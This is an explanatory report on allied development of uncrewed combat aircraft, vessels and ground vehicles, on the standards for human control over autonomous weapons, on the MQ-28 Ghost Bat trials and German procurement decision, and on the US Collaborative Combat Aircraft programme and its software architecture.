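# Allied development of autonomous combat aircraft, submarines, surface vessels and ground vehicles, and human control over them

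## What the machines are, why allies build them together, and what human control means

The United States and its allies are building military aircraft, surface vessels, submarines and ground vehicles that have nobody aboard and can carry out parts of a mission without an operator. "Uncrewed system" is the general term for a vehicle with nobody aboard, whether a person steers it from a distance, it follows a stored program, or it acts on its own sensors. Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a given function without further human input once someone has activated it. A remotely piloted drone may have hardly any autonomy even though it has no crew, while a crewed warship whose guns shoot down missiles automatically has a good deal of it.

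### Four kinds of vehicle

The best-known aircraft of this kind are collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. A person in another aircraft or on the ground directs them. According to the US Congressional Research Service, the US Air Force is considering them for air combat, strikes on ground targets, electronic warfare and reconnaissance.

Uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs) range from machines the size of a torpedo to extra-large ones (XLUUVs) the size of a bus or bigger. The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) lists their uses as watching large areas of ocean, protecting cables and pipelines on the seabed, and supporting naval operations, including strikes. Seawater blocks nearly all radio signals, so a submerged vehicle must operate for long periods without instructions.

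Uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) stay within reach of radio and satellites, but they share the water with ferries and fishing boats. They have an established role in hunting mines and are increasingly used for patrol. The Pentagon is reportedly developing small armed versions, autonomous jet skis, under the name Project Whiplash (Just Security, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

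Uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) carry supplies forward, bring wounded soldiers back, clear obstacles and sometimes mount a gun. Of the four types of machine, they have the most difficulty navigating, because ditches and tall grass, which aircraft don't face in open sky, can stop them. They are also the most likely to meet civilians.

### Why states want them

According to Shephard Media's *Focus on economy over capability highlights the cost imperative for CCA success*, the US Air Force based its first round of collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) on the view that it needs many aircraft at once against an opponent of similar strength, and can afford them only if each one is cheap. Frank Kendall, as secretary of the Air Force, put the price at around $25 million per airframe. *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International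 Studies, a Washington think tank, described the aim as thousands of aircraft flying under the command of fighter pilots.

Low cost is also a military advantage in itself. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that in November 2026 the officials setting up the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command described its mission as building uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply while "winning the cost exchange". The cost exchange is the balance between what one side spends to attack and what the other spends to stop it. A defender who fires a $1 million missile at a $100,000 drone spends ten times what the drone cost, even if the missile hits. This argument applies less well to a $25 million jet, and it weakens with each feature that raises the jet's price.

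A commander can also send an uncrewed aircraft first into the range of air defences, or an uncrewed boat into a minefield, and accept losses that would be hard to accept with people on board.

All this creates a demand for autonomy. If every vehicle needs its own remote pilot, a thousand vehicles need a thousand pilots and a thousand radio links. Enemy jamming is another reason for autonomy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the expected benefit of weapons that find their own targets is that they can operate where communications are poor or absent.

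### One attack, step by step

The term "autonomous submarine" is inexact because autonomy applies to the individual functions that run without a person, not to the whole machine. A jet may hold its course and plan a route around a storm by itself, but be unable to fire until a pilot presses a button. Engineers distinguish the software that keeps a vehicle stable and on course from mission autonomy, the software that works out how to do a task (route, formation, search, tactics). Neither kind of software makes the vehicle an autonomous weapon.

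The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses the term "autonomous weapon" only for weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) expressly excludes systems that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, similarly counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from its operator. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC even counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, though the US directive excludes them. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, such as surveillance submarines, however autonomous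 they are.

Suppose a commander sends an uncrewed jet across the front to find and destroy a mobile air-defence radar.

| Step | What software can do | Where a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Fly the route, avoid terrain, plan around threats | Set the route limits and no-go areas |
| Search | Pick a search pattern, divide the area among several aircraft | Fix the area and the time allowed |
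| Detect | Pick a signal or shape out of the background | Watch the sensor feed |
| Identify | Match the signal or image against a stored library | Confirm or reject the match |
| Select | Choose among matching radars and rank them | Name the target before launch, or choose from those found |
| Approve | Treat a match as permission to attack | Permit or forbid the attack |
| Release | Time the shot and guide the weapon | Call it off while that is still possible |
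| Assess | Compare the scene before and after | Judge the damage, order or refuse a second strike |

Designers have already automated most of this sequence for some purposes. The Phalanx gun, in US Navy service since 1980, searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement (Aurel Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). But Phalanx shoots at targets such as incoming missiles, where civilians are mostly absent, while the jet in the example is looking for a vehicle on land that may have stopped beside a school.

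Selection is the hardest of the eight steps to define. Sari shows that in NATO doctrine it is a long process of narrowing down possible targets. The alliance's political council decides which sets of targets the military may consider. Staff develop candidates, check the intelligence behind them, and assess whether each is a lawful military objective and falls within the rules of engagement. They rank the candidates that pass and send a list to the units, whose crews must positively identify a target before attacking it. When targets turn up unexpectedly, as mobile radars often do, staff apply the same criteria faster and less formally.

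A machine that "selects" therefore works within choices that people have already made, and weapons differ in how much those choices leave open. A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates selects nothing. Sari judges that a weapon performing the entire process on board, from discovery to legal validation, is unrealistic for now because it would need close to the computing power and data of an intelligence headquarters. UN experts reporting on Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya described a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari points out that their account does not establish that the drones performed the entire process on board.

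Existing machines lie in between. A person picks a category of target, such as a type of radar, and the machine finds individual examples. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, works this way. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target to dive into. It searches a set area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human approval.

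Even where a person must approve an attack, the approval can involve little judgment. Armed forces already use AI to find, sort and rank possible targets long before a weapon leaves the ground, and Sari writes that in some cases this may reduce the operator's decision to confirmation. A pilot with four seconds to respond to one highlighted icon, for example, can formally approve an attack with little time to assess the target.

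### In the loop, on the loop, and the standards behind them

The usual terms for human control describe a person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) adds a human out of the loop, which it equates with full autonomy, where the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

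These phrases fit the Pentagon's categories only loosely. The directive treats the on-the-loop case, which it calls "operator-supervised", as one type of autonomous weapon. Just Security roughly equates the directive's semi-autonomous weapons with those that have a human in the loop. But the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has to select the target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, and need not approve each shot. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when its seeker switches on.

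The difference can matter a great deal in practice. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The Department of Defense text partly answers this by ruling out a general class or a particular model of tank as a "specific target group". If the drones can no longer tell the original tanks from others of the same model, they have arguably become autonomous weapons in mid-flight, with no change to their software.

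A system can also be under closer human control than its label suggests. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can run the whole mission cycle by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still decides whether to engage, which means there is a human in the loop. The same hardware can therefore fall into different categories depending on how its users operate it.

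Many states and campaigners judge whether an arrangement is good enough by the standard of meaningful human control, which requires that people understand, and be able to govern, how a weapon chooses and engages targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a group of academics who favour arms control for robots, treated the phrase as undefined and set out to define it using the ethical and legal arguments against machines that select and attack targets on their own. The ICRC's proposed rules are more specific. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, confine use to places without civilians, and require supervision by someone able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

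US policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself, without manual control or a human in the loop. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, the policy requires it to break off or get fresh input from an operator.

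Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had reissued this wording without clearing up its ambiguity. American officials say the vagueness is deliberate because the right amount of judgment varies with the situation. They have a point, since a ship's crew under missile attack cannot approve every shot, yet few people think the gun is out of control. But because the standard has no fixed minimum, an outsider can almost never show that a weapon has failed it. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried revision could put allies at risk as well as American troops.

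The Harpy shows how far apart the standards are. Suppose a commander launches a weapon of this type over a strip of coast for two hours, having checked that the only radars expected there belong to the enemy. It fails an in-the-loop test because nobody approves the strike. It could pass the American test, since a person studied the situation and decided to launch, and the weapon is limited to a set area and time. The United States would also require three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and three again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defence waived this for urgent need. Under the ICRC's proposals, the target is acceptable because a military radar is a military objective by its nature, and the limits on time and area count in the weapon's favour. But if nobody can call the weapon back, and one of the radars moves next to a fishing harbour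 in the second hour, the attack breaks the ICRC's conditions. It might still meet the American standard, at least if the commander had no reason to expect the move.

### Four ways of building together

All of these judgments become more complicated when states share a machine. Allies do so anyway to split the cost and to be able to fight side by side. The Australian Department of Defence says that fighting side by side is the purpose of AUKUS Pillar II, the part of the Australian, British and American partnership that develops advanced technology other than nuclear-powered submarines. Planners distinguish between interoperable systems, which can work together, and interchangeable ones, which can replace each other, so that one ally's weapon, software or operator fits another's vehicle.

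The most ambitious form of cooperation is joint funding of one vehicle, which France, Germany and Spain attempted with the Future Combat Air System. No single state is the originator, so before anyone knows what the source code will be worth, the partners have to agree who owns it, who sees the test data and whether one of them can block another's exports.

Sharing a software standard requires much less. Each country keeps its own vehicle, and the standard specifies the connections so that one company's mission autonomy software can run on another company's aircraft. The U.S. Air Force announced in February 2026 that it had validated such an open architecture for its CCAs, and in June it set up a competitive marketplace with six suppliers of mission autonomy. An ally that adopts such a standard can write its own software and keep its code and data private. The state that created the standard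 can still revise it, and U.S. export rules still apply to any American software the ally buys.

AUKUS has chosen interchangeable payloads for its undersea vehicles, meaning the sensors, navigation equipment, weapons or other equipment a vehicle carries to do its job. Under the plan the UK Government published in May 2026, each of the three countries will first develop payloads for a different type of effect, and the other two will be able to fit them to their own vehicles. Joint payloads will come later. Deliveries are due to start in 2027. Each country can therefore keep its own designs, but will depend on the others for the payloads it doesn't make. A payload that has to recognise a ship needs data on what that ship looks or sounds like. Neither the British nor the Australian account of the project specifies who will hold such data or the source code, or whether one partner may use another's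 weapon without asking.

The last form is purchase with local integration, in which a state buys a finished vehicle and adds its own radios, control stations or weapons. The Dutch agreement of April 2026 to acquire prototype CCAs with the US Air Force, which Air Combat Command presents as a partnership, falls somewhere between this and joint funding. A purchase tends to leave the seller with the most control. American sales and transfers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons need approval under US rules on technology security and foreign disclosure, and a seller also has commercial reasons to keep its source code. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, the Department of Defense must show that programmers can change it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A foreign buyer without the code would have to wait for the seller to make those changes. Human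 Rights Watch has the opposite concern, that the United States no longer has exclusive control over such weapons once they leave the country. Both concerns can apply to the same sale, because the buyer can decide when to launch the machine while the seller still determines what it can recognise.

### Three questions for every machine

How much control people have over any of these vehicles depends on who gives the order, whether the order can reach the vehicle, and how anyone knows that the vehicle will carry it out.

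The first question is harder to answer in an alliance than in a national force. The pilot directing an uncrewed jet may serve a different country from the one that owns it, and the signature library the jet uses to recognise hostile radars may come from a third. Having a human in the loop provides little assurance if nobody can say who that person is and whose rules they follow.

A command to stop is useless if it cannot reach the machine, as with a submarine at depth or an aircraft under heavy jamming. A human supervising on the loop then cannot intervene, and the machine does whatever its designers set it to do when it loses contact, whether that is to wait, turn back, keep searching or attack. Under the American stop-or-ask rule, the machine can then only stop, because it has no way to ask.

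Confidence that a machine will do as ordered depends on testing and on how much risk the testers accept. The Pentagon defines failure broadly, to include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations. It says it aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it rejects seeking the lowest possible risk by never firing. An ally that buys a machine without doing its own tests also adopts the American view of how much risk is acceptable.

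## The MQ-28 Ghost Bat: an Australian and American combat drone offered to other allies

The MQ-28 Ghost Bat is a collaborative combat aircraft that Boeing Defence Australia, a subsidiary of the American aircraft maker, developed with the Royal Australian Air Force. In tests it has shot down a target drone and dropped a bomb. Boeing has offered it to several allies, including Germany, which considered buying about a dozen but decided against it in October 2026.

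### Who built it and who paid

Boeing launched the programme in 2017, according to Jennings (2026) in *ILA 2026*. In *Air Force’s Ghost Bat combat drone program given official go-ahead*, McLaughlin (2025) described six years of joint development up to December 2025, which the Air Force helped to fund. The Air Force would therefore have joined in about 2019.

On 9 December 2025 Pat Conroy, Australia's minister for defence industry, announced A$1.4 billion to move the MQ-28 from prototypes into production and then into service. The money covers seven more aircraft, new sensors, command systems and ground infrastructure, according to the Australian Department of Defence transcript *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). Earlier that year, in *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone*, Conroy had put the government's investment at A$1 billion. This brings public funding to about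 A$2.4 billion, excluding any spending by Boeing. Conroy said that about 70 per cent of the aircraft's content is Australian.

According to Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon*, Australia has contracted for 18 Ghost Bats. Eight of them are test aircraft. Conroy's stated aim is at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. The Air Force flies 72 F-35As, so meeting that ratio for the F-35A alone would require at least 216 uncrewed aircraft.

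Nobody has published the Ghost Bat's price, so it is unclear whether Australia can afford such numbers. Conroy wants each one to cost a tenth as much as a crewed combat aircraft, and he expects larger orders, including exports, to lower the price. The Next Web's *Boeing upgrades the Ghost Bat with internal weapons and longer range* put the likely price at tens of millions of dollars. A tenth of the price of a $100 million fighter would be $10 million, so on that estimate the Ghost Bat still costs more than Conroy wants.

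Glen Ferguson, Boeing's director for the programme, also rejects the label "attritable", the military term for an aircraft cheap enough to lose. But he came close to the term's usual meaning when he added that losing a Ghost Bat would not change a commander's course of action, while losing an F-35 might.

### Blocks 1, 2 and 3

Boeing calls the successive versions blocks. The eight Block 1 aircraft are for testing. Block 2 is now going into production, and Australia has ordered nine. Conroy expected the first to leave the production line by the end of 2026, while Boeing moves the work from its Melbourne factory to a new one at Wellcamp in Queensland.

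Both weapon tests used a pylon under the fuselage. An external missile or bomb makes an aircraft easier to detect on radar, which partly defeats the purpose of a stealthy shape. Block 3 will therefore have internal bays that hold either two air-to-air missiles or four small bombs. Its wing is 25 per cent larger, and D'Urso (2026) reported in *Boeing Unveils New Capabilities for MQ-28 Ghost Bat* that the larger wing allows another 2,000 pounds of fuel, weapons or equipment and a maximum take-off weight of 12,000 pounds (5,400 kg). Jennings gives 12,000 pounds as the engine's thrust. The figure is more plausibly the weight, because a jet with as much thrust as weight could climb straight up.

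Australia has ordered only one Block 3 so far. Ferguson said in June 2026 that Boeing would build the first in 2027 and that the Ghost Bat would enter Australian service in 2028. Boeing says Block 3's software will follow an American government standard so that customers can fit their own weapons, command systems and mission autonomy.

The nose is also interchangeable and can carry different sensors, including an infrared search-and-track unit, which finds other aircraft by their heat. Conroy presented this flexibility as a way to keep an adversary unsure whether a Ghost Bat was there to observe or to attack. That uncertainty also gives an adversary reason to treat every Ghost Bat as armed.

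### Control from an E-7A

In 2025, one operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail took control of two Ghost Bats for a mission against an airborne target at the Woomera test range in South Australia. The E-7A is a converted airliner with a large radar, and its crew track air battles and direct other aircraft.

The test showed that one person could be in charge of two of the aircraft at once, but it showed less about how much work that involved. Neither Conroy nor Chappell said which orders the operator gave, what happened to the target or whether either drone simulated a shot. The orders affect the workload, since an operator who only sets a patrol area can manage more aircraft than one who has to position each of them for an attack.

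### The missile shot at Woomera

On 8 December 2025, also at Woomera, a Ghost Bat used an AIM-120, the Air Force's standard medium-range air-to-air missile, to destroy an Australian-made Phoenix jet target drone. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* identified the firing as part of Trial Kareela 25-4.

Of the Ghost Bat's trials, this one has the fullest public account of who did what. ASDNews' *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2025) gives Boeing's version. The Ghost Bat, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet took off from separate places. Once they were airborne, an operator in the E-7A took "custodianship" of the drone, meaning responsibility for safety and for overseeing the engagement. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the Ghost Bat, identified the target and tracked it, and all three aircraft then shared the data. The Ghost Bat adjusted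 its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

Chappell's account agrees on the main points. The Super Hornet supplied the target data and handed the target over to the E-7A, where the custodian authorized the Ghost Bat to engage. Neither Boeing nor the Air Force has named the custodian.

Boeing nevertheless advertised the test as an "autonomous weapon engagement". It was not autonomous in the sense used by the Red Cross and the Pentagon, because a crew identified the target and a person approved the attack, which kept a human in the loop. The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) interpreted the test as the Ghost Bat carrying a weapon for others to aim. That role is more modest than Boeing's wording implies, but it is useful because a fighter crew can track an enemy from a distance while a drone closer to the danger fires.

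The claims to a world first also differ. Boeing said no autonomous aircraft had previously completed an air-to-air engagement with an AIM-120, which does not rule out earlier engagements with other missiles. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) more cautiously called the Ghost Bat "one of the first" collaborative combat aircraft to hit an aerial target with a live weapon. It also credited support from the US Navy, the US Air Force and its research laboratory, and Raytheon, which makes the missile, but did not specify what each contributed.

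Chappell called the shot "a full combat replication test". The test involved one missile and one target drone on a controlled range, and neither Boeing nor the Air Force said whether the target manoeuvred or whether anyone tried to jam the links between the three aircraft. Those links carried both the target data and the permission to fire, so jamming them would have made the test harder.

### Valiant Shield 2026

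In June 2026 a Ghost Bat deployed to the island of Rota, in the Northern Marianas, for Valiant Shield, a large exercise that US forces hold every two years. It worked with the US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which is developing ways to use collaborative combat aircraft. Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing Ghost Bat participates in US exercise* (2026) listed F-35s, F-15EXs and several radar and electronic-warfare aircraft among the other participants. The magazine also reported Boeing's claim that the Ghost Bat was the first collaborative combat aircraft to join a multinational exercise of this kind.

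The plan was to practise defensive and offensive missions against other aircraft, but reports of the exercise mention no weapon release or particular target and do not identify who was in command. Shortly before the flights, D'Urso (2026) wrote in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Take Part in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* that it was unclear whether fighter crews or operators elsewhere would control the drone. Boeing's later description, that it flew "alongside crewed platforms", doesn't establish who controlled it.

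The person directing the aircraft could have been an American, an Australian or a Boeing employee. US Air Force photo captions describe the Ghost Bat as Boeing Defence Australia's own test aircraft, and it was flying in support of an American unit. The exercise showed that the aircraft could deploy abroad and fly with another country's fighters. It does not establish that an American crew can take over an Australian Ghost Bat, which interchangeability would require.

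### The first bomb

At the start of December 2026, Boeing announced the Ghost Bat's first bomb drop. The aircraft released a GBU-39/B Small Diameter Bomb, a light precision weapon, at the US Navy's Point Mugu range in California. Boeing did not disclose the date of the drop, the type of target or the conditions of release. Newdick and Rogoway noticed that the company's video showed technicians loading a bomb without a live warhead.

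According to Boeing's account in Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026), the aircraft operated autonomously after launch and manoeuvred to a release position that kept it at a distance and reduced its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing employee in a ground control station then authorised the Ghost Bat's first bomb drop, although the Royal Australian Air Force and the US Navy both took part in the test.

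The source of the target data is not public. Boeing called the target "designated" but did not say who designated it or with what sensor. The only other aircraft that Newdick and Rogoway mention is a Super Hornet that followed the Ghost Bat out of Point Mugu for safety. This version of the bomb steers itself to fixed coordinates, so someone may have entered them before take-off, in which case the drone did not have to find the target itself.

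Boeing said the Ghost Bat "successfully employed" the weapon but did not report how close it landed to its target. The video shows the release, but the only evidence that the strike succeeded is Boeing's statement. Newdick and Rogoway point out that the drop had a precedent, since the American XQ-58 Valkyrie had already released a small attack drone from its weapons bay.

### What the aircraft decides, and what happens when the link fails

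In these tests, people decided what to attack and whether to attack it. The Ghost Bat autonomously navigated into position, carried out part of the weapon release and, in the bomb test, landed. Nobody has published an account of a Ghost Bat finding, identifying and choosing a target for itself. The infrared sensor on its nose may give it some ability to do so, but the weapon trials don't show whether it does.

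In every trial where the controller is known, operators aboard an E-7A or at a ground station commanded the MQ-28. Boeing says it designed the aircraft to team with several generations of fighter, but a fighter pilot did not give the order to fire in either weapon release. One practical reason to use the E-7A is that its operators have a wide radar picture and do not have to fly the aircraft themselves. However, losing one large, valuable aircraft could leave several drones without a commander.

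After the bomb drop, Colin Miller, head of Boeing's development division Phantom Works, said that the test had kept "humans firmly in control". That is a fair description of the test, but later users could allow less human control, because Boeing is also offering buyers the ability to change the command system and the mission autonomy. With the same airframe, an air force could require human approval for each shot or write software that lets the aircraft attack anything matching a stored description.

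Distance also limits control. Jennings lists control beyond the line of sight among the improvements in Block 3, which suggests that earlier versions need a controller within direct radio range. The Earth's curve blocks the line of sight between two aircraft at 40,000 feet once they are roughly 490 nautical miles apart, and between a ground station and an aircraft at that height at about half that distance. Boeing advertises a range of 2,000 nautical miles, so a Ghost Bat can fly well beyond its controller's reach unless another aircraft or a satellite relays the signal. An enemy can try to jam that relay.

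When Boeing and the Air Force announced these trials, they did not explain what the aircraft does if it loses contact. It can land by itself, so flying home is presumably one option. Germany wants its own combat drone to fly home if it loses contact, according to UNITED24 Media's *Germany Eyes MQ-29 and Valkyrie Drones for Future Unmanned Fighter-Bomber Fleet* (2026). A harder case arises if an operator authorises a shot, the link drops, and an airliner then strays into the area. The drone would hold its fire if the approval lapsed with the link, but if the approval stood, nobody could withdraw it. The public record does not indicate which would happen with the Ghost Bat.

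### The offer to Germany

Germany wanted collaborative combat aircraft by 2029, shortly before its Tornado strike aircraft retire in 2030. Armin Papperger, chief executive of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, reportedly told investors in August 2025 that Germany could need around 400 of the new aircraft, though he had an obvious interest in a high number.

The German government wavered on the Ghost Bat from early on. In February 2026 UNITED24 Media, citing the German outlet Hartpunkt, reported that plans to choose the aircraft were on hold while the defence ministry looked at alternatives. Black Belt News Network (2026) reported that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, inspected one at the Amberley air base in Australia on 27 March and said Germany was considering it.

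Four days later Boeing and Rheinmetall announced a partnership. Rheinmetall would be the "system manager", responsible for connecting the aircraft to German command and weapon systems, adapting it to national requirements and maintaining it (Breaking Defense's *Rheinmetall teams with Boeing for German Ghost Bat offer*). Engineers from both countries would test new software and hardware in a digital environment in Germany (Barton, 2026, *Rheinmetall and Boeing partner MQ-28 Ghost Bat for Germany*).

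The Australian government made its own offer to Berlin, modelled on a 2024 deal for armoured vehicles. By then, according to Grosswald's *Australia Pitches MQ-28A Ghost Bat to Germany*, Germany had already dropped the idea of a direct award and was comparing several aircraft. In June Boeing showed the Block 3 design in Berlin as the version on offer. It also brought in the German missile maker Diehl Defence and the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz, as Defence Industry Europe's *Boeing expands German MQ-28 Ghost Bat industry team* reported. German legislators approved a combat-drone procurement in July, according to Aviation Week's *Germany Green-Lights Responsive Launch Demo, CCA And Laser Efforts* (2026), but no Ghost Bat contract followed.

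### What Germany would have controlled

*Boeing and Rheinmetall German CCA Capability Path* (Joint Forces News, 2026) reproduces a company press release of 10 August that gives the fullest account of the offer. Germany would fit its own sensors, weapons and mission software to the Australian airframe. German industry would develop the software, integrate the mission systems and keep the resulting intellectual property, and could reuse the work in later German drones.

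Germany would have bought the aircraft and integrated its own systems, gaining much more local control than such purchases usually bring. With its own mission software, Germany could have set its own rules for approving an attack and corrected faults without waiting for Boeing. German weapons would also have made the country less dependent on American missiles and bombs, the only ones the Ghost Bat has released so far.

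The offer to keep intellectual property "within the German industrial ecosystem" did not promise it to the German state, which might have had to negotiate with Rheinmetall instead of Boeing. The companies also did not say who would hold the source code that keeps the aircraft stable and on course, whether German engineers could change it, or who would own the data that the aircraft uses to recognise targets.

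### Berlin drops the quick purchase

On 16 October 2026, a Boeing representative told Breaking Defense that the German defence ministry had told the company it would not buy the Ghost Bat directly. Three days later, Conroy confirmed that Germany would hold an open competition and said he welcomed it (Militarnyi's *Germany Abandoned Plans to Directly Purchase MQ-28 Ghost Bat Uncrewed Fighter Jets* (2026)).

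Berlin has given no official reasons. The ministry cited procurement rules and the need for parliament to review such matters first, and Boeing referred questions to the ministry, according to InternetUA's *Німеччина відмовилася від прямої закупівлі MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2026). The available explanations come from the press, especially Politico's report on internal German papers, which 吳 (2026) summarised for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk in *轉向歐洲自主！德國改「競爭優先」路線 要MQ-28幽靈蝙蝠「入列排隊」*. Germany had considered buying about 12 Ghost Bats, at an initial cost of more than €800 million, as a stopgap while it ran a competition. The internal assessment found that the aircraft would need major changes for ground attack and could not be ready by 2029. It also found the German-led designs immature. 吳 also reported that Germany's broader motives were to give German and European designs more time and to keep control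 of sensitive mission software.

The public record gives some support to the doubts about ground attack. In August Boeing and Rheinmetall said flight tests showed that the Ghost Bat could meet German requirements for both air and ground targets. Boeing did not announce a bomb drop until December, and that test used an inert bomb on an external pylon. The version offered to Germany would have internal bays and does not yet exist.

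Timing is a weaker reason. Testing of the candidates may start in 2027 and the winner may enter service in the early 2030s, which would also miss the 2029 target. A dozen Ghost Bats, even if late, might still have arrived sooner. That makes cost, industrial policy and control of the software look more important, although the leaked papers don't show how officials weighed them. The cost was high, at about €67 million per aircraft. That is well over twice the $25 million the US Air Force had in mind for its own drones, though the German sum may have included much besides the airframes.

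If the motive was control of the software, the German government evidently considered the August offer inadequate or did not want to rely on it. Boeing and Rheinmetall can try again in the competition, which they plan to enter against Airbus's version of the Valkyrie, Helsing's CA-1 Europa and possibly others.

Boeing has other prospects, but none is close to an order. It has offered the Ghost Bat to Poland as a companion to the F-15EX fighter, and Japan agreed in 2025 to cooperate on the aircraft without committing to buy it, according to The EurAsian Times (2026). EX2's *Australia and UK revive Defence Industry Dialogue* reported that British engineers are to watch trials at Woomera and may host some in the United Kingdom. The US Navy has also shown interest. Australia is the only country known to have ordered the aircraft so far, and it has to pursue Conroy's one-tenth price without the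 export orders that were supposed to help achieve it.

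## The US wingman aircraft and the software standard shared with allies

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is buying uncrewed jets from two competing companies and has separate contracts for the software that carries out the jets' missions. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, builds the FQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril builds the FQ-44A Fury. *Vengeance and Fury* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, announced the names in September 2026. The prototypes are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.

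The Netherlands has joined the programme, and other allies may follow. How much control an ally would have over such an aircraft depends largely on the standard that connects the software to the airframe.

### From 150 aircraft to 500

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril, four months ahead of schedule. Together they are to build at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force had invited all five original bidders, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to compete again before it chose the same two. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter purchases, said the size of the orders would depend partly on how well the companies deliver "at speed and scale".

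In September, Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, reported that the target had grown to at least 500 aircraft by 2032. Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, gives the long-term goal as roughly 1,000. If the first 150 arrive by the end of 2030, industry would have to deliver about 175 a year for the next two years to reach 500. That is more per year than the June plan required in total by 2030, although some of the deliveries could be a later type of aircraft, which the Air Force calls Increment 2.

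The Air Force keeps the aircraft's price secret. Helfrich said only that it meets or beats the goal of a third of the cost of an F-35, which is less than roughly $30 million. Kendall's earlier figure of about $25 million is consistent with that. At $30 million each, 500 airframes would cost $15 billion and 1,000 would cost $30 billion, excluding software, weapons and fuel. Shephard's *USAF plans major CCA expansion with new suppliers and billions in funding* also put the planned spending in the billions.

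One of the prototypes, the YFQ-42, has now fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported the test on 2 December. The Ghost Bat has fired the same type of missile, but only from an external pylon. Such a launch tests the aircraft and the missile but does not establish who would identify a target in combat or give permission to fire.

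### How A-GRA divides the software

The Air Force calls its approach "software sold separately" (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). It depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned set of rules for connecting mission autonomy software to an aircraft. A consortium that includes the Air Force wrote the standard and a development kit for software companies, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

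A-GRA splits the aircraft's software in two. The aircraft maker supplies the flight autonomy, which Helfrich described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* as the parts closely tied to flying safely. Another company can supply the mission autonomy, which handles tactics. A simple patrol order shows how the two would work together:

1. A fighter pilot or an operator on the ground tells the aircraft to patrol an area.
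2. The mission autonomy works out how to do it, for example which pattern to fly and where to point the sensors.
3. It sends an instruction across the interface, such as a point to fly to, with a height and a speed.
4. The flight autonomy moves the control surfaces and sets the engine, and keeps the aircraft within its safe limits.
5. Information such as position, fuel and sensor readings comes back across the interface, and the mission autonomy adjusts its plan.

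Only steps 2, 3 and 5 involve the mission software, so one company's software can replace another's if it sends and receives messages in the same format. The flight autonomy can carry out a command to turn left without receiving the reason for it.

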